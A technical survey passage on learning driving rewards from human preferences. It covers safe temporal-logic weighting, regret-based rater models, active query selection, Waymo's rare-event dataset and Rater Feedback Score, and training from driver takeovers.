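All the methods so far can teach the car a dangerous habit if enough answers favour it. For example, some drivers prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) let people's answers affect only how the car obeys the rules, not whether it does.

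One method expresses traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Each requirement gives a trajectory a margin, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. When several requirements must all hold, the trajectory's score is the smallest of the weighted margins. The method learns the weights, which must all be positive, from people's comparisons of trajectories.

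In the following made-up example, a car must stay behind a crossing and below a speed limit while a pedestrian is on it.

| Trajectory | Distance margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster approach, stops well back | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Slower approach, stops closer | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops furthest back, but speeds | 5.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

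The weights determine which of the two legal trajectories scores higher. The third cannot score higher than either of them with any positive weights, because a negative margin multiplied by a positive number stays negative.

Eight participants each compared 50 pairs of rule-following trajectories at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. The weighted rules correctly predicted 77.0% of held-out answers at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, while a linear Bradley-Terry reward predicted 75.7% and 88.4%. With so few people, these gaps are too small to show that one method predicts better, but they suggest that the guarantee did not reduce accuracy much. The researchers also asked the stop-sign questions twice, and every method was less accurate for participants who answered less consistently.

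The safety test used only one participant's answers, from the stop sign scenario. The researchers paired 100 rule-breaking trajectories with rule-following ones. The Bradley-Terry reward, trained only on pairs in which both trajectories obeyed the rule, ranked the rule-following trajectory higher in 40% of the new pairs. After training that included 50 of these pairs, it did so in 87% of the rest. The weighted rules scored 100% both times, which is mathematically guaranteed.

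The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula, and it applies even when a rule fits the situation badly. If the formula forbids leaving the lane, the reward function will rank waiting behind a cyclist above leaving the lane to overtake, even on an otherwise empty road and no matter how many answers favor overtaking.

The original method also tried weights at random, so it could miss the best ones. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) reduced the search to a standard type of problem that a solver can answer exactly. To do this, they took logarithms, which turn the products of weights and margins into sums. They tested it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data, not on everyday driving.

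### Do people judge the total or the decision?

Most of these methods assume that a rater's preference depends on the total reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is wrong, and give an example of two clips in which a car is moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because it ends before the crash, while the scrape lowers the second clip's total. The researchers expect most people to prefer the second clip.

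They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a trajectory falls short of the best possible driving. If chance plays no part, it is

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that the best possible driving would collect from that state onwards. The Bradley-Terry formula stays, with regret in place of reward, and the trajectory with less regret is more likely to win. The two trajectories in a driving query begin in the same state, so V(start) cancels out. The rater then in effect compares R + V(end), the reward so far plus the prospects at the end of the clip.

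*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a variant in which the last term can be the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. *SP3O* (2026) falls between the two models, assuming that viewers can work out how the driver they are watching would continue, but not that they know the best possible driving.

The learned weights can depend on which model of raters' choices is used. In the earlier cyclist example with double weight on progress, waiting had a reward of 1.8 and the narrow pass 2.1. Suppose the clip of the pass ends with the car still in the opposite lane and traffic approaching, which makes its prospects worse by 1.0. If raters judge by total reward, they choose waiting 43% of the time. If they judge by regret, they choose it 67% of the time. If the program wrongly assumes that they judge by total reward, the extra votes for waiting will make it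 overestimate how much people care about clearance. The car may then hang back behind cyclists even when nothing is coming.

How much harm this does depends on how the score is used. A planner that picks the best of several short trajectories should consider where each one leaves the car, so a score that includes the car's prospects after the trajectory ends suits it, provided the features can express them. Reinforcement learning already adds up rewards over a long drive, so if each reward also includes the car's prospects, the program counts the same future many times.

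The models also differ in how they treat luck. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet no oncoming traffic, the total reward is high even though the decision was bad. For cases that involve chance, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each action, so the overtake still adds to the regret.

They also prove that when raters judge trajectories by total reward, their answers can lack information a planner needs. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A rater who judges outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so a planner can't tell from the answers whether to gamble. Raters who make random errors are more informative here, because how often they err indicates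 how large the differences in reward are.

Regret predicted people's answers better in an experiment with online workers, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that matched human preferences better. But the task was to steer a delivery vehicle around a simple grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. Using regret also means assuming that people recognise the best action when they see it, which is doubtful for an emergency manoeuvre that few raters have ever performed.

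People may not naturally follow either model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that they could move people's answers towards a chosen model. Training people to follow it worked well, though in a follow-up the effect didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because the training was tiring. Just rewording the question helped in some settings but not in others. A driving team should therefore decide whether it wants raters to judge the outcome or the decision, and tell them which.

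The length of the clips also matters. If both clips run until the car is safely back in its lane with similar prospects, the V(end) terms nearly cancel, and the two models predict almost the same answers when there are no chance events. If a clip stops halfway through an overtake, each rater has to guess what happens next.

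## Which trajectories should people be asked to compare?

A program that shows raters random pairs of trajectories wastes many of their answers. Raters all make the same choice when one car drives sensibly and the other spins in the road, and they choose almost at random when the two trajectories are nearly alike. In active query selection, the program uses the answers so far to choose the next pair.

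### Building a query from scratch

The 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues generates the whole query, including the traffic situation. As Bıyık and Sadigh describe it, a query consists of a starting state, the actions of the other cars, and two sequences of steering and acceleration commands for the rater's car. A simulator turns these into two trajectories through the same scenario. All four parts are lists of numbers, so an optimiser can adjust them together. For example, it could place a slow car just ahead to test how a rater trades clearance against progress.

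Researchers often give the program less freedom than this. In their experiments, Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other car's movements to make the trajectories more realistic, and had the program choose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* used a prepared pool of 7,000 queries, made by combining its 40 scenarios with trajectories from its 19 reward functions.

### Volume removal

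To choose a query, the program needs a score for how useful the answer is likely to be. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal. The "volume" is the program's total belief, spread over all possible weights w. When a rater answers A, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each w by the probability that a rater with those weights would have chosen A. Before the program rescales the beliefs to add up to 1, some of the volume has therefore disappeared. The score of a query is

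volume removal = min{ E[1 − P(A, given w)], E[1 − P(B, given w)] }

where E is the average over the current beliefs. The two terms are the volumes that the answers A and B would remove. The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it scores the query by the smaller one and picks the query with the highest score. A query with a foregone conclusion scores badly, because the expected answer removes almost nothing.

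This procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next query without planning the ones after it. The best whole sequence is too hard to compute. Sadigh and colleagues proved that, given ln(1/ε) times as many queries, the greedy method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy. Guaranteeing 95% of that volume (ε = 0.05) takes about three times as many queries.

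In the 2017 user study, participants had similar driving preferences. Bıyık and Sadigh later found the same with ten other people, and attributed this to the task mostly capturing ordinary driving.

### Two identical trajectories get a perfect score

The convergence bound is useful only if volume removal is a good measure of a query's value, and that measure has a serious flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query showing the same trajectory twice is a global optimum of the volume removal objective, although the answer carries no information.

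With two trajectories, the probabilities of choosing A and B add up to 1 for any weights, so the two volumes in the formula also add up to 1. The smaller volume therefore can't exceed 0.5, which is its value when the trajectories are identical.

The method had worked in practice because the optimiser usually missed the true optimum and got stuck on other high-scoring queries, many of which were informative. But even when the two trajectories differ, they can be very hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely beforehand. Volume removal splits the range in half by having a person compare 4.9 with 5.1. A perfect rater's answer would rule out half the possibilities, but a real person can't see the difference.

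### Information gain

Their replacement is information gain, the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty about w. It can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(average P(A)) − average H(P(A))

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The second is the rater's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights the rater might have. A good query therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the rater can give with confidence.

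The earlier example shows what this changes. It has three equally likely sets of weights for clearance and progress: (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2).

| Pair | Chance of choosing A under each set of weights | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical trajectories | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A has 0.4 more clearance and 0.4 less progress | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
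| A has 2.0 more clearance and 2.0 less progress | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A has 1.0 more of both | 0.95, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In each of the top three rows, the average chance of choosing A is 0.50, so the program's uncertainty is 1 bit and volume removal gives the pairs the same score. The rater's uncertainty, however, differs between them. With differences of 2.0, it is 0.53 bits for a rater with weights (2, 1) or (1, 2) and 1 bit for a rater with weights (1, 1). The average is 0.68 bits, so the information gain is 0.32 bits. With differences of 0.4, every kind of rater is close to guessing, so the gain is almost zero. Both scores are low for the pair in the last row, because A is better on both features and everyone is likely to choose it.

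Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, and greedy selection comes with the same kind of guarantee, this time about information.

### How much easier are the questions?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores in a simulated driving task with 100 randomly chosen reward functions. Simulated raters answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes chose the trajectory with the lower reward. When they had to choose one of the two trajectories, they gave 3.5 wrong answers on average under information gain and 5.3 under volume removal. The learned weights also approached the true ones faster under information gain.

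This gap seems to come more from volume removal selecting hard questions than from information gain selecting unusually easy ones. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than picking queries at random.

The researchers also gave the simulated raters an "about equal" option. Unlike the workaround of counting a tie as half a vote for each side, their model gives a tie its own probability:

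P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R_B − R_A))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

Here δ is the smallest difference in reward that a rater notices, and P(B) is the first formula with A and B swapped. With δ = 1, the value in the experiments, a rater answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 4% of the time when they differ by 4. When raters had this option in the driving task, wrong answers fell to 1.7 under information gain and 2.2 under volume removal. The option also stops an identical pair from being a perfect volume-removal query, because the most likely answer is now known in advance. The 2021 journal paper by Bıyık and colleagues reports that the option helped volume removal a great deal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

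Fifteen people then did the driving task. Each answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier (p < 0.005), and were significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the two options apart on those questions (p < 0.05). Afterwards, each participant saw two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned from their answers to one method's questions. They significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

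The result on ease is more convincing than the result on final preferences, which comes from a single pair of trajectories per person. Participants also first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. That probably made them behave more like the linear raters that both methods assume.

Information gain depends on that assumption more than it may appear to, because the program uses its model of how people answer to predict which questions are easy. If two trajectories differ greatly in their features but look alike on the screen, the program will rate the question as easy even though the rater will be guessing.

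### When to stop asking

An answer is worth less once the program has a good idea of the weights. The stopping rule mentioned earlier makes this precise. Bıyık and colleagues gave each query Q a cost c(Q), measured in bits, and had the program choose the query with the largest value of

information gain(Q) − c(Q)

It stops if that value is negative.

In the running example, suppose the pair with differences of 2.0 is the best one available, the rater keeps choosing A, and the program stops when the next question is expected to provide less than 0.1 bits of information. The first question is expected to provide 0.32 bits, the second 0.20, the third 0.12 and the fourth 0.08, so the program stops after three questions. By then it assigns a probability of 84% to the weights (2, 1).

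The proof that this stopping rule is optimal relies on diminishing returns: on average, the program learns no more from a question asked after others than from the same question asked now. So if no single question is currently worth asking, no list of questions is either. However, the proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance, whereas a real program picks each one after seeing the previous answer. One answer can make a particular follow-up more informative, so continuing past the rule's stopping point would sometimes be worthwhile.

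A query's cost can represent more than the rater's time. In their simulations, the researchers assigned a lower cost to queries whose trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. They set the scale of the cost using 100 simulated raters and tested the stopping rule on another 100. In every task, the rule ended the queries close to the best moment.

### Choosing several queries at once

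Selecting trajectories carefully takes computing time, and the rater has to wait. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulations, the original volume-removal method took an average of 79.2 seconds to produce each query. At that rate, a rater would wait 3.3 hours for 150 queries.

Choosing ten queries at a time and updating the beliefs only after all ten answers cut the time to about 5.5 seconds per query, or 14 minutes for 150. If the aim is to learn one reward for a whole group, different raters can also answer the queries in a batch at the same time. The comparison somewhat favors the batch methods, because they chose from pairs that the researchers had generated beforehand, while the original method searched a continuous space.

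The ten highest-scoring queries make a poor batch because they are often nearly identical. Successive elimination, the method that did best overall, starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries. It finds the two with the most similar feature differences, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

In a simple test system, selecting queries in batches took more queries to reach the same accuracy than selecting them one at a time, but fewer than selecting them at random. One-at-a-time selection did poorly on two of the other five tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing objects into baskets with a robot. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser got stuck on bad queries.

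The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for batches. To guarantee 95% of the best strategy's volume, the program needs about 3 times as many queries as that strategy when it chooses them one at a time, and about 30 times as many when it chooses them in batches of ten. The batch figure is pessimistic because the proof assumes that nine of the ten answers provide no information. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) replaces successive elimination with a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar queries, and its guarantee has the same form.

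Ten people each answered 150 driving queries chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering, though only in one scenario and with the car's speed fixed.

### Asking which feature mattered

Another way to get more information from a rater is to ask a second question about the same pair. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the rater says which trajectory is better and then which feature most influenced the choice. With seven features, the second answer can carry up to 2.8 bits, while the comparison can carry at most one.

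The model of the second answer resembles the model of the first. A rater is more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs greatly between the trajectories:

P(names feature i) = exp(β wᵢ dᵢ) / [exp(β w₁ d₁) + exp(β w₂ d₂) + …]

where dᵢ is the size of the difference in feature i, and β says how reliably people identify the right feature.

Asking for the reason makes some otherwise nearly useless pairs worth showing. In the last row of the table above, A was better on both features, and the comparison yielded only 0.01 bits. If β is 1, a rater with weights (2, 1) would name clearance as the reason 73% of the time, and one with weights (1, 2) would name it 27% of the time. Asking for the reason yields 0.11 bits, about nine times as much as the comparison.

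In the experiment, ten students answered 20 ordinary queries and 20 richer queries that also asked for the feature. The researchers fitted a reward to each set of answers and showed the students the resulting driving in ten test scenarios. The students chose the trajectory based on the richer queries 74% of the time. A richer query takes more effort to answer, so the study doesn't establish which method learns more per minute of a rater's time.

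A small pilot study unexpectedly found that people answered the comparison itself more consistently when it came with the feature question. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, the fitted consistency values imply that people choose the better one 94% of the time with the feature question and 69% without it. Thinking about reasons may have helped. But when the feature question was included, the selection method also favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

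The researchers also let simulated raters skip the feature question when they were unsure, which improved learning. They then made the selection method account for possible skips. This should have helped further, but for the one true reward they report, it lowered the final probability of the true weights from 0.016 to 0.003. They suspect that volume removal and the model of skipping work badly together.

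Feature questions work only if raters understand the features. "Distance to other cars" is clear enough, but a feature that a neural network has learned may have no name.

### Tuning a car from the passenger seat

Sometimes a planner already has a hand-written objective with a few adjustable settings, such as how strongly it penalises sharp braking. The engineers then only want to find the settings a particular passenger likes best, rather than learn a whole reward function.

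Preferential Bayesian optimisation is one method for choosing the comparisons. The passenger experiences two driving settings and says which was better. The program fits a Gaussian process to the answers, then tries a setting that has a good chance of beating the current favourite, either because its estimated score is high or because little is known about it.

Unlike a rater at a screen, the passenger has to ride through every setting the program tries. A program that starts without any data will try some unpleasant ones. Recordings of human drivers indicate which settings produce reasonable driving, so the search can begin with those. Safety is also a concern on a real road, and Bıyık and Sadigh warn that safety-critical systems need further research to ensure that the search for queries never tries unsafe inputs.

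Looking only for the best trajectory can reduce the number of questions people must answer. In their 2023 paper on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues compared a method that tries to learn the reward of every trajectory with a variant that looks only for the best one in a fixed environment. With very few answers, the variant came closest to the best trajectory. The full method took much more computing time and could do better only after many questions. But a car's environment keeps changing. A program that has found the best way past one cyclist may have poor reward estimates for the alternatives it dropped, and one of those may be best for the next cyclist.

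### Do informative queries cover dangerous situations?

Volume removal and information gain both measure how much an answer would reveal about w. Neither accounts for how often a scenario occurs or how much harm a wrong choice would do in it. If a question about parking and a question about a child running into the road would each yield 0.3 bits, information gain ranks them equally.

The search for information does sometimes lead to dangerous scenarios. On an ordinary drive, someone who would rather hit another car than leave the road behaves just like someone with the opposite preference. Only a scenario that forces the choice can tell them apart, and a program that builds its own queries can create one. Among the ten people in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, one turned out to prefer collisions to leaving the road. Another regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake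 of keeping up speed. Recordings of these two people driving would probably never have revealed this. (It is also a reason to look at the answers before building them into a car. A query can be very informative about a preference that no car should act on.)

A linear reward applies the same weights everywhere, so the program has little reason to seek out dangerous scenarios. It can learn the trade-off between clearance and progress from calm ones alone. Suppose that people care far more about clearance when a cyclist is wobbling, but no feature measures wobbling. More answers from calm scenarios will make the program more confident in weights that are wrong for the wobbling cyclist, until the stopping rule ends the questions. A Gaussian process is less prone to this error because it stays uncertain about trajectories with unfamiliar features, though it is just as uncertain about an unfamiliar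 way of parking as about an unfamiliar near-collision.

The program also skips pairs for which it can predict the answer with near certainty. For example, if it already gives collisions a large negative weight, it won't ask people to compare a trajectory that hits a pedestrian with one that brakes in time. This is efficient if the prediction is right. But the prediction comes from the same reward that the answers are supposed to correct, so it seems sensible to include some of these pairs anyway, as a check.

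*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes selection rules based on regret and on disagreement between candidate rewards, as well as volume removal and information gain. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the user choose the goal by supplying a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave. For each possible query, the program calculates the probability distribution over reward functions that would follow each answer, then how similar two reward functions drawn from that distribution would be on average. It picks the query with the highest average similarity across the possible answers. The program therefore stops choosing queries to resolve differences in weights that never affect the chosen measure.

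The method did better than the existing approach with three measures, for both linear and nonlinear rewards. A team worried about accidents could supply a measure that counts mainly how the car behaves just before a possible collision. The program would then choose questions about the weights that matter in those moments. The method has not yet been extended to large neural networks, because it needs a full probability distribution over possible rewards, which is hard to maintain for a model with many parameters.

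Even a safety-based measure can only select trajectories that the simulator can produce. In most of these experiments, the driving task used a two-dimensional road with one other car. The simulator had no cyclists, so no selection rule could have produced a query about a falling cyclist.

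## How rare are the events that matter, and can recorded driving supply them?

Real driving includes events that simple simulators lack, such as a cyclist falling, but a car has to drive a long way to record one. To build Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for unusual situations. Automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those. That left about 2,070 miles, or roughly one mile in 3,100.

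At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would drive about three such miles a year. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewers checked only what the rules had picked out, which leaves out any event that no rule described. Many of the counted events, though, are awkward rather than dangerous, such as a road closed for construction.

### What the search looks for

The rules use labels that Waymo's software attaches to its logs, including the objects it detected, their movements and the road map. Each recording goes into one of 11 categories.

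| Category | Examples of what qualifies |
| --- | --- |
| Construction | A closure that changes the route, or a worker directing traffic |
| Intersections | A turn with poor visibility, or someone breaking the rules at a traffic light |
| Pedestrians | A person hidden from view, or one who moves unexpectedly |
| Cyclists | A cyclist losing control nearby, or a group of cyclists |
| Cut-ins | A car that cuts aggressively into the lane |
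| Debris | Animals, boxes, broken glass or a flooded road |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Getting around a blocked vehicle, or merging on a freeway |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on a narrow road, or passing an open car door |
| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle that blocks the road |
| Spotlight | Unusual objects that staff found by searching with Google's Gemini model |
| Others | Anything else |

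The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. In most segments the car goes straight, a category that includes hard braking and swerving. The car changes lanes in 10.3% of segments, usually to avoid a collision or an obstacle.

As a check, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how unusual the scenes in several driving datasets were, and WOD-E2E scored well above the others. The check isn't fully independent, since Gemini also helped find some of the WOD-E2E scenes.

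### From one recorded trajectory to three rated ones

A recording of a falling cyclist shows only what the car did, so someone has to generate other trajectories to compare it with.

Waymo's raters first watch the segment and pick the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. The alternative trajectories therefore start after the car has begun to respond. Raters can judge how the car should deal with a cyclist, for example, but we learn little about whether it should have slowed down sooner.

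A trajectory-prediction model then proposes up to 64 ways to continue. A program groups these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and samples from the left, middle and right of the groups, which usually leaves fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be appropriate driving. The other two should behave differently and may be worse.

Finally, the raters score each of the three trajectories from 0 to 10, using the fixed deductions described earlier. They can step through the recording to see how close each trajectory would have come to other road users, but those road users keep to their recorded paths. For example, if the car behind would have braked to let a swerving car in, the raters don't see it brake.

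The results are scores, which can be converted into comparisons. For example, a segment with scores of 10, 7 and 4 yields three comparisons. Waymo has published scores only for the 479 segments in its validation set, so outsiders can derive at most 1,437 comparisons, far fewer than the tens of thousands typically needed to train a neural reward.

The fixed deductions also produce ties that a direct comparison might not. A trajectory with a single safety fault loses two points, and so does one that brakes needlessly and makes poor progress. Both score 8, although most people would presumably prefer the slow one. Raters may deduct more at their discretion, but only when a trajectory has several faults.

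### Scoring a trajectory that nobody rated

A driving model will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The Rater Feedback Score extends the ratings to any other trajectory by checking where it would put the car after three and five seconds. For a rated trajectory with score s, the formula is

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

d = max(Δ_along / τ_along, Δ_side / τ_side)

Δ_along and Δ_side are the new trajectory's distances from the rated one, along the road and to the side, and the τ values are tolerances. A trajectory within both tolerances has a d of at most 1 and gets the full score. Beyond that, the score falls by a factor of ten each time d rises by 1.

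| Time | Tolerance to the side | Tolerance along the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These tolerances apply if the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (about 25 mph) or more. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s. At each of the two times, the new trajectory is scored against each of the three rated ones and keeps the highest score. The final score is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

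Suppose a car is travelling at 11 m/s and its planned trajectory is 1.2 m to the side of a 10-point trajectory after three seconds. Then d is 1.2, and the score at that time is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If the plan is back within the tolerances at five seconds, it scores 10 at that time, and the average is about 8.2. If the plan were 2 m to the side at three seconds instead, the average would be 5.5.

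The formula measures how far a trajectory strays, but not in which direction. If the 10-point trajectory passes 1.5 m from a cyclist, a plan that runs 0.9 m closer leaves only 0.6 m and still scores 10.

The floor of 4 limits the penalty for driving that may be good but that no rater saw, though it also hides large differences between plans. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model turns right where all three rated trajectories turn left, and still scores 4. A plan that exactly follows a trajectory rated 0 also gets 4, so a wrong turn and a crash can get the same score.

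### Does the score measure good driving?

Across the 19 leaderboard models mentioned earlier, the Rater Feedback Score was only weakly related to average distance error. Xu and colleagues present that error as distance from the recorded trajectory, although Waymo's challenge page defines it as distance from the highest-rated one. A weak relationship is unsurprising under either definition, because the average distance counts every deviation in full, while the Rater Feedback Score ignores small deviations, caps the penalty for large ones and gives credit for following any well-rated alternative.

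A better test is whether the ratings agree with what happens when other road users can react. In a supplement to their paper, Xu and colleagues made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while the surrounding traffic responded. They graded the results on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar measures. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score also did best on these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the trajectory with the lowest average distance error. This is good evidence for the raters' judgment, but weaker evidence that the formula scores new trajectories well, because the trajectories the car followed already had ratings.

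Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, found problems with the scores given to new trajectories. They took 151 of Waymo's validation scenarios, showed annotators a driving model's trajectory alongside the recorded one, and asked whether the model's trajectory added any danger. The annotators judged that 40% of the trajectories with the highest Rater Feedback Scores did. In one scene, the recorded car gave way to a cyclist, but the model's trajectory did not. It still scored 10 because it matched a rated trajectory that didn't give way either. In another, the model's trajectory headed for the edge of the road on a sharp turn and also scored 10.

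The annotators were told to count any plausible future risk, so the 40% is not a crash rate. They used the recorded driving as the standard. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and their labels overlapped by 79%. The other two were less consistent and had trouble picturing the car's motion from a path drawn on an image.

The annotators made comparisons, each taking about five to seven seconds on average. But every new model needs new comparisons, whereas the formula can score any number of trajectories without annotators.

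These problems matter more as scores rise, partly because some teams now train their models on the score. As of October 2026, the best published result on Waymo's hidden test set was 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), about the same as the recorded driving's average of 8.13. Given Sun and colleagues' findings, a model that matches the recorded average may still drive less safely than the recorded cars did.

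### Moments when the driver takes over

Some recordings already contain a human judgment. When a person supervising an automated car takes the wheel, they probably think the car is doing something wrong, and the log records what they do instead.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 such takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers 30 seconds on either side of the takeover. About 36% of the raw logs involved navigation problems, such as missing a turn, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. These events are therefore failures of a particular driving model, and many are neither rare on the road nor dangerous.

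The logs are also imperfect training data. Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan is reasonable, and sometimes they take over too late. A model that imitates the recordings can learn to respond late.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat the six seconds before each takeover as a bad example. For each moment in that period, a program collects 134 candidate trajectories:

- 32 that the car's own model planned
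- three random variations on each of those
- the recorded trajectory
- five copies of the driver's correction, moved between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier

A neural network learns to score the candidates. In normal driving, it learns to favour the one closest to the recording. Before a takeover, this lesson gets only a tenth of its usual weight, and the researchers add another loss:

loss = ln(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

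s_alt = ln([exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)] / n)

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded trajectory, and s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the alternatives. The loss is 1.31 if s_rec is 1 higher than s_alt and 0.31 if it is 1 lower, so training pushes the recorded trajectory's score down. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison that the recorded trajectory lost. The winner's score, s_alt, is a kind of average over all the alternatives, so the researchers don't have to say which alternative was better.

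They avoid explicit pairs because nobody knows how the car's rejected plans would have turned out. The model makes a new six-second plan ten times a second, so the car drives only the start of each one. A plan that looked bad when the driver intervened might have ended well.

If the highest-scoring candidate beats the recorded trajectory by a large enough margin, the driving model is trained to copy the candidate instead of the recording. This happened for about a third of the moments before a takeover.

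The researchers tested the retrained model in 587 simulated scenarios reconstructed from other takeover logs.

| Driving model | Scenarios completed successfully |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 70.9% |
| Trained to imitate the takeover logs | 75.3% |
| Trained on the replaced examples | 81.6% |

In the hardest category, which resembled the cyclist example, the car had to get around an obstacle while traffic approached. Success in this category rose from 41% to 51%.

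The gain depends heavily on the settings. With three early copies of the driver's correction instead of five, the success rate on nearly the same scenarios was 75.9%, hardly better than plain imitation. The other traffic followed its recorded paths, and "success" meant passing automated checks, mainly for collisions. The experiment therefore shows that takeovers can teach a car to avoid more crashes, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the car's driving.

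### Building pairs from takeovers

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does build explicit comparison pairs. Its driving model runs in the CARLA simulator, where it is monitored by a rule-based program that has access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. The program takes over for two seconds if it detects a risk of collision or if its steering differs too much from the model's. Each pair ranks the program's driving above the output to which the model currently assigns the highest probability.

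The researchers collected about 5,800 to 8,600 samples in each of five rounds. In each round, the model first learned to imitate the program's corrections and then trained on the pairs. The share of test routes it completed on time and without violations rose from 25.4% to 40.8%. After one round, the share was 29.8% with imitation alone, 33.2% with the pairs alone, and 34.9% with both.

These results are hard to compare with those of Ren and colleagues, who also tried a version with pairs, which succeeded in 76.3% of scenarios, compared with 81.4% for their own method on the same cases. Their pairs treated the recorded trajectory as better even when the driver had reacted late. In *TakeAD*, a program with perfect information decided when to intervene, and the corrections lasted only two seconds. Pairs seem to work when the correction is reliably better than what it replaces, which is a safer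 assumption for this program than for a startled driver.

However, the program's choices are not human preferences, so a model trained on them learns the program's rules, including any that people would disagree with. Even pairs from real drivers may reveal little about everyday trade-offs. Yang and colleagues point out that preference training may achieve little if the compared trajectories don't expose a meaningful trade-off, and comparing a near-crash with a successful rescue often won't expose one.

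### Fixed scores for each kind of mistake

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a smaller dataset that avoids rating each trajectory separately. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, including accidents, road closures, construction zones, snow, heavy rain, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Some of these situations count as rare because they are uncommon in earlier datasets. Night driving, for example, counts because about 88% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, take place during the day.

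Each scenario has three reference trajectories, and each reference gets its score from its category.

| Category | Highest score |
| --- | --- |
| What the expert driver did | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre, 20% faster or slower | 7 |
| Reasonable driving that ignores the navigation instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

A planned trajectory takes its score from the most similar reference. In the top three categories, it can lose up to two points for jerky or winding driving. Unlike Waymo's formula, this one gives a crash a lower score than a wrong turn. But the categories depend on judgments that raters might reject. A trajectory 20% slower than the expert's loses three points even in heavy rain, when some passengers would prefer the slower speed.

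In a simulator, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Distance from the expert's trajectory had a correlation of −0.45, which is negative as expected, since a larger distance should mean worse driving. The new score is therefore somewhat more informative than distance, but it is far from a substitute for closed-loop testing.
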